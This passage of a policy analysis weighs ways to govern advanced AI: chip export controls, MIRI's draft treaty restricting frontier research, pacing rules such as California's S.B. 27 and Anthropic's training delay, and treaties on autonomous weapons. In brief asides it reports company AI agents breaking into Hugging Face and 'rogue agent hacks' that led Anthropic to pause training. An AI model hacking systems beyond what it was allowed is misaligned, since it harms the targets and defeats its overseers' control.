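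The January rule is something like an experiment. If Chinese companies buy all the H200s they can get and the lag then shrinks, chips were the constraint. If Beijing lets them buy freely and they still prefer Huawei's chips, the controls have probably already created the competitor that critics warned of. Researchers would need BIS to publish how many H200s it licenses and how many arrive to use this evidence.

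Even a perfectly enforced export control restricts only who gets a system. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to an American company, and no chip rule would have stopped them. The June order's terms would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while locking out Anthropic's own foreign safety researchers. A lead over China gives American companies time to make their models safer, but they could as easily use it to look for more powerful methods, and neither a chip control nor a licence for finished models would stop that research.

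## The case for restricting research itself

Chip controls and licences both rely on dangerous models needing a lot of computing power to train. But better training methods keep letting developers reach the same level of ability with fewer chips. If that continues, rules on chips and releases will only delay dangerous models, which is why some people conclude that governments must supervise or stop part of the research.

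Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, make this case in detail and attach a draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, and their main fear is that superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, would escape human control and cause human extinction. They cite an estimate that the number of operations it takes to reach a given ability falls threefold each year. If a dangerous ability takes C₀ operations today, then after t years it takes

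C(t) = C₀ / 3ᵗ

Suppose C₀ is 10²⁶ operations, and a developer rents H100 chips at $2 an hour and runs them at half their peak speed:

| Years from now | Operations | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 56 million | $110 million |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 690,000 | $1.4 million |
| 8 | 1.5 × 10²² | 8,600 | $17,000 |

By the eighth year, 16 chips that fit in McGinnis's garage could do the job in about three weeks. A regulator could keep lowering its compute threshold, but it would soon be licensing university departments and then hobbyists. Progress can also jump, as it did in 2017 with the transformer, the design behind most language models. The transformer cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years' progress at the usual rate.

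The trend may not last, and tight limits on chips would also slow the research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites work finding that researchers developed around half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. But several of the most important innovations work differently at small and large scale, so someone with only eight chips might never learn how good an idea was.

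Defences would also have eight years to improve. Someone who trained a model in 2034 that matched today's most dangerous one would be attacking computers that better models had helped to secure. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, will stay much cheaper than defending against them. That seems plausible for engineered viruses and less so for most hacking, so the case for restricting research depends a lot on the danger in question.

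### Seven kinds of restriction

A government that accepted the argument could choose among measures of very different severity. The table runs from the mildest to the strictest.

| Measure | Who would apply | Who decides | What a researcher could no longer do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on public funding | Anyone seeking a grant | The funding agency | Do the listed work with public money |
| Review board | Anyone starting a project in a listed field | A committee at the institution, or a national one | Start before the board approves |
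| Registration of research plans | Laboratories in a listed field | Officials keep the register and, in stricter versions, can object | Run an experiment that is not on the register |
| Review before publication | Authors of papers and code | A panel of scientists and officials | Post results without clearance |
| Classification | Anyone who wants access to secret results | A security agency | Discuss the results with people who lack clearance |
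| Cap on experiments | Nobody, though companies report their computing | A regulator or legislature sets the cap | Run more experiments once the allowance is gone |
| Criminal ban | Nobody, since no permission exists | The legislature, and then the courts | Do the work at all |

Funding conditions are easy to impose but would not cover most frontier AI research, because companies pay for it themselves. Governments have tried several of the other measures in biology, medicine and physics.

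### Biology and medicine

In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared creating a new disease by accident. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions that increased with the estimated risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned these precautions into rules in 1976. A laboratory with NIH money needed approval from a local biosafety committee, had to do riskier experiments in sealed rooms, and could not do some experiments at all.

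The feared epidemic never came. NIH began relaxing the rules in 1978, as evidence accumulated that the danger was smaller than people had thought, and a large biotechnology industry grew up. So a government can restrict research early and loosen the restrictions later without destroying the field.

But the rules did affect who got results first. In 1978, a Harvard team that wanted to produce insulin from a human gene had to fly to a high-security laboratory in Britain. Genentech, a new company, used DNA that chemists had built from scratch, which fell outside the strictest rules, and produced insulin first. Asilomar also makes restricting research look easier than it would be for AI, because the biologists were a small community with little money at stake and could contain bacteria in a sealed room.

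In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals. NIH halted 21 projects and later let 10 of them resume. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review, and only a handful of projects reached the review panel in the following years.

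The main difficulty was deciding which experiments the pause covered. In 2016 NIH judged that work on bat coronaviruses by EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit group that collaborated with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, fell outside the pause. EcoHealth still had to stop and report if a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. NIH told Congress in 2021 that EcoHealth had failed to promptly report an experiment in which a modified virus made mice sicker. EcoHealth disputed this. Deciding whether the pause applied to an experiment meant predicting its result. AI researchers would have the same problem, since they often can't tell how much a training method will help until they try it.

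University ethics boards are the closest model for the boards that Yampolskiy and Fox proposed for AGI projects in 2012. Congress required them in 1974, after newspapers revealed that government doctors in Tuskegee, Alabama, had for decades left syphilis untreated in hundreds of Black men. A researcher who wants to experiment on people submits a plan to a board of at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution. The board can approve the plan, require changes or reject it. These boards have made informed consent routine, though researchers complain of delays and nobody has a good measure of how much harm the boards prevent.

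These boards would need to change in two ways to oversee AI research. The federal rules mostly cover publicly funded research and trials of medical products. When Facebook altered the emotional content that nearly 700,000 users saw in 2012, Cornell University's board decided it had no authority over the experiment because the company had run it for its own purposes. Under the same rules, boards are supposed to ignore the long-range effects of applying what the research discovers, but those effects are the whole reason to have a board for AI.

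Review before publication has a weaker record. In late 2011 a US advisory board asked two teams to leave out details of how they had made bird flu spread between ferrets. The board had no power to block publication. It changed its mind after seeing revised papers, and journals published both in 2012. A panel reviewing AI research would need legal power over authors, who can post their papers and code online without going through a journal. It would also need many reviewers or a narrow list of topics, because one machine learning conference received more than 20,000 submissions in 2025.

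### Nuclear secrecy

Classification goes further, because it restricts conversation as well as publication. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, suggest the Atomic Energy Act as a model. Since 1946 that law has treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, even if the person who worked it out never had any connection with the government. An AI version would let chosen agencies classify particular lines of research. A graduate student who found a much cheaper way to train a model might then break the law by explaining it to a supervisor without clearance. (US courts would probably object to much of this on free speech grounds.)

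Scientists began keeping nuclear research secret before governments did. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, persuaded colleagues to hold back papers that might help Nazi Germany build a bomb. The most important of these, from 1940, showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Keeping the graphite result secret may therefore have greatly hindered the German program.

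Secrecy worked less well in the long run. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, with help from spies. Between 1964 and 1967 an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and they succeeded. Mark and Scher observe that nine states have nuclear weapons, and that there are no widely publicised reports of anyone else having them. Secrecy probably helps explain that, but the difficulty of getting enriched uranium or plutonium explains more of it. The nearest equivalent in AI is chips, and if MIRI is right, developers will need fewer and fewer of them. Classifying AI research would also come late, since the basic methods are public and companies already keep many of their newest ones secret.

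### MIRI's draft treaty

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues combines most of these measures with limits on chips. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Anyone whose chips had more combined computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. People could still use existing models.

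Scher explains that the treaty splits restricted research into controlled research, which may continue under monitoring, and banned research, which must stop. The ban would focus on work likely to make general-purpose models more capable. It could also cover work that makes the treaty harder to enforce, such as methods for training one model on many scattered computers.

OpenAI could keep selling its current models but could not look for a better way to train the next one. Its staff might have to register plans for controlled research and submit papers for review before publication. A company working on self-driving cars could carry on, because the treaty exempts AI for specific applications. Approved training runs might be limited to methods on an official list. The exact boundary of the ban is undecided and will be hard to draw, because a technique invented for a narrow model may work just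 as well in a general one.

The draft requires each country to prohibit and prevent the banned research but leaves the penalties to national law. Scher thinks they could plausibly include prison. He guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, methods that now improve threefold in a year would take ten to a hundred years to improve that much. This calculation assumes people still do most of the research. A few people with good AI agents could perhaps do much more, which is one reason MIRI wants the halt to begin before AI can automate the work.

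The halt could last decades. Countries might lift it once researchers had built a record of solving alignment problems over several years. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that no government is ready to sign. They also accept that officials could abuse the power to track researchers, but argue that a superintelligence in the hands of a few company executives would concentrate power far more. This argument will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is likely to arrive fairly soon.

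### Limits on pace

Proposals in the United States mostly aim to slow research at the largest companies. The draft SAFE AI Act would let CAISI, the federal testing unit, make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, such as computing power. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues read these clauses as a power to ban fully automated AI research. CAISI could presumably also require, for example, an engineer to approve each large experiment an AI agent proposes.

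A limit on inputs would be easier to follow than a limit on capabilities, because a company knows how many chips it is using but can't know how capable a model will be until the model is trained. But a limit on inputs would still let capabilities grow through better methods, unless it also covered the experiments that produce those methods.

S.B. 27, a California bill that State Senator Josh Becker introduced on 8 December 2026, would restrict AI research itself. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes two limits that would begin in April 2027 and apply to companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research and development. Such a company could use only a fixed share of its computing power for that work, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents. For a set period after finishing a model, the company could sell it and use it for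 safety work, but could not use it to help develop a better one. The bill leaves both the share and the period blank.

Lifland and his co-authors work with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and advised one of the bill's sponsors. They support the bill but see a large gap in it, because both limits cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Methods improve so fast that a new model just below that threshold may outperform an older one above it, so companies could do their research with the smaller models. They might also leave the research to start-ups, which could use the newest large models without waiting.

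Waiting periods may also delay AI progress less than their length suggests. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait after each new model would postpone superintelligence by 37 days in total. Researchers lose little by waiting because they can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These figures come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they are not independent of the project's other estimates.

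### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining (the main training run) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the decision. Anthropic had also paused some training for several weeks over the summer after two incidents involving its models, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

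Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The search for better methods continues during the delay. If methods improve threefold a year, six more weeks of research would make the run about 14 percent more efficient when it starts. This is a forecast from one group's model, but it fits the argument that limits on training achieve little without limits on research. However, Anthropic also had aims other than postponing capabilities, and six weeks spent making the weights harder to steal could still be very worthwhile.

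Anthropic will also try a 14-day waiting period before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds this hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

Even a much longer pause by one company might not achieve much. Suppose one company would build a dangerous model in ten months and its nearest rival in twelve. If the first company stops for six months, the rival still builds the model in month twelve, so the pause delays the danger by only two months and the first company loses its lead. If a rule stops both for six months, the danger arrives six months later and the gap between them stays the same. A pause by one company delays the danger by the length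 of the pause or by the gap to the next company, whichever is shorter. Amodei says US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

A rule would also make it easier to know what had stopped. One commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* asked whether Anthropic had merely finished pretraining some models and would now use the chips for later stages of training, and outsiders have no good way to tell. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), cites the competitive pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone.

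Amodei also wants legal speed limits, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A country's lead over its rivals limits how long it can pause, just as a company's does. Scher and colleagues (2025) estimated that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues reply in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that an American slowdown would also slow China, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and fewer methods to steal. That would probably lengthen the six months, but it can't help once Chinese researchers reach the frontier themselves.

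### Objections

Safety research often uses the same methods as research that makes models more capable. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers began largely as safety work, and it also helped make ChatGPT a successful product. A broad ban would stop such work, while an exemption for safety would give companies a reason to relabel other projects as safety research. MIRI's treaty would at least leave existing models available for study, but some safety problems may appear only in more capable models, and a halt would prevent anyone from studying those directly. For projects that serve both purposes, registration and review seem better than a ban, since a reviewer can judge each experiment separately.

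Another objection is that strict rules slow careful people the most. A laboratory that registers every plan waits for approval while a careless one carries on, much as the Harvard team flew to Britain while Genentech worked at home. This is a strong objection to voluntary pauses, but a weaker one to a law that covers every company able to afford a frontier training run, because there are few such companies and officials know who they are. But if methods keep getting cheaper, more people outside the rules will be able to do harm.

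The hardest objection to answer is that a ban may drive research into secret state projects. Secrecy can also prompt a rival state to start its own project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from the journals, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme. If leading AI researchers suddenly stopped publishing, foreign governments would draw similar conclusions.

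A secret project would probably move more slowly than today's companies, because it would have fewer researchers to recruit and would struggle to buy chips unnoticed. It might also be more dangerous, with no outside testers and nobody free to publish a warning. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a hidden project against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. Much depends on whether governments could detect such a project. Armed forces and intelligence agencies would be the most likely to run one, and the EU's AI Act does not cover their own use of AI.

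## The case for starting with military uses

Many people who want binding rules on AI would begin with the armed forces, especially autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch called for a ban in 2012 and helped found Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, the following year. AI researchers joined in July 2015, when Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced an open letter at a conference in Buenos Aires. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers among the first signers, and by January 2016 Stop Killer Robots counted 3,037. In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), widely seen as the guardian of the law of war, asked states to adopt new binding rules.

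These groups give several reasons for starting with weapons, and some are a good deal stronger than others.

### The reasons

Autonomous weapons can kill people, a danger that is easy to understand without technical knowledge. The 2015 open letter, reproduced in EDGE3 Technologies' *EDGE3 Signs Open Letter from AI and Robotics Researchers* (2015), gave the example of armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who fit a description. In a joint appeal, the UN and the ICRC described machines targeting humans as a moral line, according to Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). In August 2026 they warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing" it, as quoted in The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*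 (2026) stresses the danger to civilians if governments do nothing. But the harm that is easiest to picture need not be the largest, since a model that helped someone start an epidemic could kill far more people than a drone.

Governments would also be regulating something they already control, since they buy the weapons, train the crews and decide when to attack. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires its parties to check whether each new weapon would be legal to use. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) calls these reviews essential but insufficient, because states disagree about what existing law requires of autonomous weapons. A treaty could settle some of those disagreements without creating a new regulator for private companies. But each government would be policing itself, often in secret. Armed groups can also build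 crude autonomous weapons from commercial drones and free software, regardless of what governments agree.

Earlier arms treaties give negotiators models to follow. The 2015 signers cited the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and blinding lasers, which scientists in the relevant fields had broadly supported, according to Stop Killer Robots (2015). The ICRC adds the example of anti-personnel mines, which it considers rudimentary autonomous weapons because a mine explodes when it senses a footstep, without anyone deciding to fire it. Most states agreed to ban those mines in 1997 but left anti-vehicle mines legal. Mines are easier to identify than autonomous weapons, though, because the same drone could be legal or illegal depending on its software.

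Timing is another difficulty with this argument. The ICRC itself says the most successful bans came before anyone had used the weapons in battle, as with certain exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding lasers in 1995. Autonomous weapons are already in use, mostly against missiles, radars and warships. It may be too late to ban even the ones that target people before their first use. A UN panel reported in 2021 that drones had pursued retreating fighters in Libya, and that one type could attack without a link to its operator. The panel did not establish whether any drone had picked a human target by itself.

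Banning a use also avoids the need to define research. The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon by what it does once activated, whether or not it contains any AI. A university could therefore keep publishing methods for recognising objects in video, and a company could keep training frontier models. The ICRC notes that the bans on anti-personnel mines and blinding lasers did not stop work on similar technology for use against equipment. This should appeal to researchers. Portside's *Autonomous Weapons* records that the 2015 signers acted partly out of professional concern, fearing that killer robots would tarnish their field and set off a public backlash against AI.

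This is probably the best practical reason to begin with weapons, but it limits what a weapons treaty could achieve. Such a treaty would not have applied to the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they were not weapons. The ICRC's proposal covers the design of weapons as well as their use, so somebody would still have to decide when targeting software becomes part of a weapon.

The 2015 signers were most worried about an arms race. If one major power built autonomous weapons, they argued, others would follow, and the weapons would become cheap enough for terrorists and dictators to buy. A race would also weaken safety, since an army that expects its enemy to field a new system soon has a strong reason to cut its own testing short. Companies that supply both armies and the public might then take the same shortcuts in civilian products, though there is little evidence for this.

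A treaty on autonomous weapons would leave most of the military AI race unregulated. The ICRC's analysis excludes drones that are autonomous only in navigation and software that recommends targets to a human officer. Two rival armies could obey every rule the ICRC proposes and still compete freely in intelligence analysis, cyberattacks and planning.

### Opinion polls

Campaigners also argue that the public supports them. The polling company Ipsos surveyed people online in 26 countries in December 2018 for Human Rights Watch, and in 28 countries between November 2020 and January 2021 for Stop Killer Robots. It told respondents that the UN was reviewing the strategic, legal and moral implications of autonomous weapons, and that these weapons, unlike current drones, could select and attack targets without human intervention. It then asked how they felt about using such weapons in war.

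In both surveys, 61 percent of respondents were opposed. Support was 22 percent in the first and 21 percent in the second, and the rest were unsure. The 2018 survey found majorities against in China (60 percent), Russia (59 percent) and the United States (52 percent), though half of respondents in India were in favour. Asked for their reasons, 66 percent of opponents agreed that allowing machines to kill would cross a moral line.

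This opposition is broad and hardly changed in two years. But the question mentioned a UN review of moral implications before asking for an opinion, which may have made people warier. It also asked about the weapons in general, not about a treaty, so respondents could dislike autonomous weapons and still want their own army to have them. In a survey experiment published in 2016, the American political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans became more supportive of developing autonomous weapons when told that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them when this would protect American troops. Both Ipsos surveys also predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which made drones far more familiar. The polls show that a government would face little public resistance to signing a treaty, but they are much weaker evidence that voters would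 punish a government for refusing.

### The two-tier proposal

Few governments want to ban every autonomous weapon, because a full ban would include the guns that defend ships against incoming missiles, which a human may be too slow to shoot down. The usual proposal therefore has two tiers, prohibiting some weapons and restricting others. The ICRC set out an influential version in 2021 and has since explained the legal reasoning at length.

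Someone who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or when or where, whereas someone who fires a rifle normally knows what they are shooting at. Humanitarian law still requires a person to judge whether each attack is legal. The ICRC concludes that the user must make that judgement at the moment of activation, for every strike the weapon might carry out, over the whole area and for the whole time it is active. This is possible only if the weapon is predictable and the circumstances are simple.

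The first tier would prohibit two kinds of weapon:

- weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain
- weapons designed or used to target people directly

The second tier would permit other autonomous weapons, within limits. They could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The rules would also limit how long they operate, how large an area they search and how many times they strike. Armies could use them only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. As far as feasible, a person would have to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off in time. A weapon that nobody can supervise this way would need a mechanism that destroys or disables it.

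The effects of limits on area and time multiply. If one civilian vehicle an hour enters every 10 square kilometres of a war zone, a weapon that searches 400 square kilometres for two hours may come across 80 of them. One that searches 25 square kilometres for half an hour will probably meet one or two, and an officer can realistically check an area that small beforehand.

Most of this is close to what armies already do. The ICRC finds that they typically use autonomous weapons against military objects, away from civilians and under real-time supervision. That should make the second tier easier to accept. But the ICRC also finds that armies are investing in swarms and in weapons for a wider range of targets, so the rules would restrict them more every year.

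### A drone that hunts radar and one that hunts people

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. For decades, armies have had versions that home in on radar.

Suppose a commander wants to destroy an enemy's air-defence radar with a drone whose target profile is the radio signal that this type of radar gives off. The radar is a military object when the commander launches the drone, and it will still be one when the drone arrives two hours later. Under the ICRC's proposal, the commander could use the drone after checking that the search area contained no civilians, setting a time limit and keeping an operator ready to cancel the attack. The enemy might still move the radar next to a hospital during those two hours, or set up a decoy transmitter there. The operator is supposed to catch such changes, which is hard if the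 enemy is jamming the link to the drone.

If the drone had a camera and a new target profile, an adult carrying a rifle, the first tier would prohibit it, however accurate it was. Carrying a rifle doesn't prove that someone is a fighter, and even a fighter may become illegal to attack within seconds by surrendering or being wounded. The ICRC gives the example of a soldier who lays down a weapon and raises his hands. To a sensor, his movements could look much like those of a soldier about to shoulder the weapon and fire.

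Even highly accurate software may target many civilians. Suppose the drone's software correctly classifies 99 percent of the people it sees, and that an area holds 20 fighters and 2,000 civilians. It would identify nearly all the fighters but also mistake 20 civilians for fighters, so about half of its targets would be civilians. On an empty stretch of front line the same software would make few such mistakes, which is the best argument for permitting anti-personnel drones there. But some of the fighters it found would be wounded or trying to surrender.

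The radar drone is an offensive weapon, so the ban the 2015 signers wanted on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control" might have covered it, depending on what "meaningful" requires. The ICRC's line between people and objects is clearer, but the moral argument doesn't fully support it, because a drone that destroys a tank usually kills the crew. If the objection is that a machine should never choose to take a life, it applies to the crew too. The legal argument supports the line better, since a tank remains a military target, while a person in the street with a rifle may not.

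The ban on unpredictable weapons is the less settled part of the proposal. When the ICRC first announced it, one expert told Defense One (2021) that debate would shift to the meaning of terms like "unpredictable". The ICRC has since asked for a "reasonable degree of certainty" about a weapon's effects, without proposing a number or a test. In one passage it is most concerned about machine learning that changes how a weapon works after an attack has begun. Elsewhere it lists weapons that incorporate machine learning as likely to be unpredictable, whether or not they change during an attack. The broader reading could cover a radar drone that used a fixed, thoroughly tested neural network to recognise antennas. Military powers would be much more likely to accept the narrower reading.

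In *ICRC calls for new legal rules to address autonomy in weapons systems*, Stop Killer Robots welcomed the proposal as a very significant step. Governments have discussed versions of it since, but have not agreed to negotiate it as law.

### Talks in Geneva since 2014

Most of the diplomacy has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which produced the ban on blinding lasers. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

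Members first discussed autonomous weapons at an informal meeting in May 2014, and a formal group of government experts began work in 2017. In 2019 members endorsed 11 guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. A review conference in 2021 ended without agreement to negotiate a treaty. In 2023 members asked the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

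The experts adopted a report in September 2026. Diemer (2026), in *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»*, called the agreement a first success. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, thought that the two countries had heavily watered the report down. (Løvold, who wants a treaty, writes a newsletter published by the advocacy group Lex International.)

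When the seventh review conference opened on 16 November 2026, Russia refused to adopt the agenda because of a dispute over observers' rights, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding protocol, a treaty attached to the convention. The most quoted count of their allies, 98 states, comes from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist, a legal news site, describes the 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating one, so the number firmly committed is probably lower. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough.

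Løvold followed the changes to the proposed mandate during the week:

| When | What the experts would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely restating existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", its legal force undecided |
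| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and both disappeared from the final text. The experts will draft their instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only after that whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

### Collapse or progress

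*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes the Swiss foreign ministry calling the result "a significant step forward". The ministry had an interest in praising the result because a Swiss ambassador chaired the conference, but its claim has some merit. Under the new mandate, the experts must produce an instrument that states can accept or reject, rather than just elements of one, as in the 2023 mandate. Neither Russia nor the United States blocked the new mandate.

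Most supporters of a treaty saw the outcome as a collapse. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. In 2023 it had joined the UN Secretary-General in urging states to finish such rules by 2026, but drafting alone will now last until 2028. Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States got the process they wanted, in which either can veto binding rules at any later stage. He also concludes that states serious about such rules will have to pursue them in another forum.

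The pessimistic reading fits the evidence better, at least for a binding treaty within the CCW. The words removed overnight would have committed states to prohibiting something, and nothing in the new mandate makes Russia or the United States more likely to accept them in 2028. Two more years of delay also matter a lot because, by the ICRC's own reasoning, a ban would work best before armies develop the weapons. But the drafting may still be useful, since willing states could adopt the rules in another forum if the experts produce clear ones on targeting people.

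### Votes in the General Assembly

The obvious alternative is the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. It has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by a large majority in each of three successive years:

| Date of vote | For | Against | Abstained | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | For |
| 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | For |
| 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against |

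Russia voted against all three resolutions. The first asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, the second set up consultations in New York in 2025, and the third urged states to complete the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations. None banned a weapon or opened treaty talks, so a vote in favour committed a government to very little. That probably explains why these majorities are so much larger than the 98 states counted in Geneva.

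The UN General Assembly could open negotiations by majority vote. It adopted the Arms Trade Treaty that way in 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus. However, a treaty binds only the states that join it. Negotiators could go ahead without the United States and Russia, but they would have to decide whether rules that don't bind two of the largest military powers are still worth having.

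## The case for leaving military uses to existing law and national policy

The United States and Russia argue that armed forces already have enough rules governing autonomous weapons and that a treaty would add little or do harm. India and Israel make versions of the same argument.

### The argument against a treaty

Humanitarian law applies to every weapon, including those developed after states wrote it. A commander who sends a drone to kill civilians commits a war crime whether a pilot or a computer steers it. Russia told the UN in 2024 that it saw no convincing reason for new limits on autonomous weapons or for adapting humanitarian law to them.

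War crimes generally require intent, so a commander who launches a drone in good faith may commit no crime if the drone mistakes a bus for an army truck. Governments also disagree about what existing law requires. The ICRC thinks the user must be able to judge every strike at the moment of activation. US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that sets no minimum.

The United States also argues that autonomy can protect civilians. In a 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks, it urged states not to "stigmatize or ban" the technology. Munitions could deactivate themselves after a battle, for example, and a robot could wait longer than a soldier before shooting, because no soldier would die if the enemy fired first. Most of this is compatible with the ICRC's two-tier proposal, which would permit accurate weapons aimed at military objects. The two positions conflict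 mainly over drones that target people, because better software might one day make fewer mistakes than soldiers.

Lethal autonomous weapons are also hard to define. China said in 2018 that the term should cover only weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started and that learn by themselves. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China would give up nothing by agreeing to ban it. A definition that negotiators agree on in 2028 might also fit the weapons of 2040 badly.

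The last objection is that rivals would cheat. A drone with a camera and a radio link may need only new software to pick its own targets, and that software is most valuable when the enemy is jamming the link. A country that kept its promise could therefore lose to one that didn't. The worry is serious, but it applies equally to the humanitarian law these governments rely on, since no inspector checks an army's targeting decisions either.

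### What existing rules require

The oldest alternative to a treaty is the legal review in Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. For the radar-hunting drone, government lawyers would first ask whether any treaty bans it outright, as treaties ban poison gas and blinding lasers. They would then ask whether it causes needless suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. The answer to the last question depends on tests of its sensor, including tests with decoys and civilian transmitters nearby. The lawyers can then approve the drone, reject it, or approve it with conditions, such as a ban on using it near airports.

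Article 36 does not require a government to publish the result of a weapons review or show it to anyone. Many parties to the protocol have no known review procedure. The United States never joined the protocol, though it has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since 1974. Software makes reviews harder, because lawyers may learn little about a drone from last month's review once an update lets it recognise new targets.

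The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012, adds a second check. Autonomous weapons must undergo realistic testing, and their design must let commanders and operators exercise human judgement over the use of force. Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the armed forces receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part at both stages, joined by the under secretary for research at the first and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

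The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike. It exempts some systems from senior review, including supervised ones that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive senior review, but not legal review, when there is an urgent military need. The Pentagon last revised the directive in January 2023, and OpenAI's contract of February 2026 still cites that version. Because the directive is department policy, the department can change it without Congress, but Congress now requires notice of changes and waivers.

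The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. Nearly 60 countries have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. Governments have also held three summits on responsible military AI. About 60 countries backed the outcome at each of the first two, in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

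| | Legal force | What a government must or should do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
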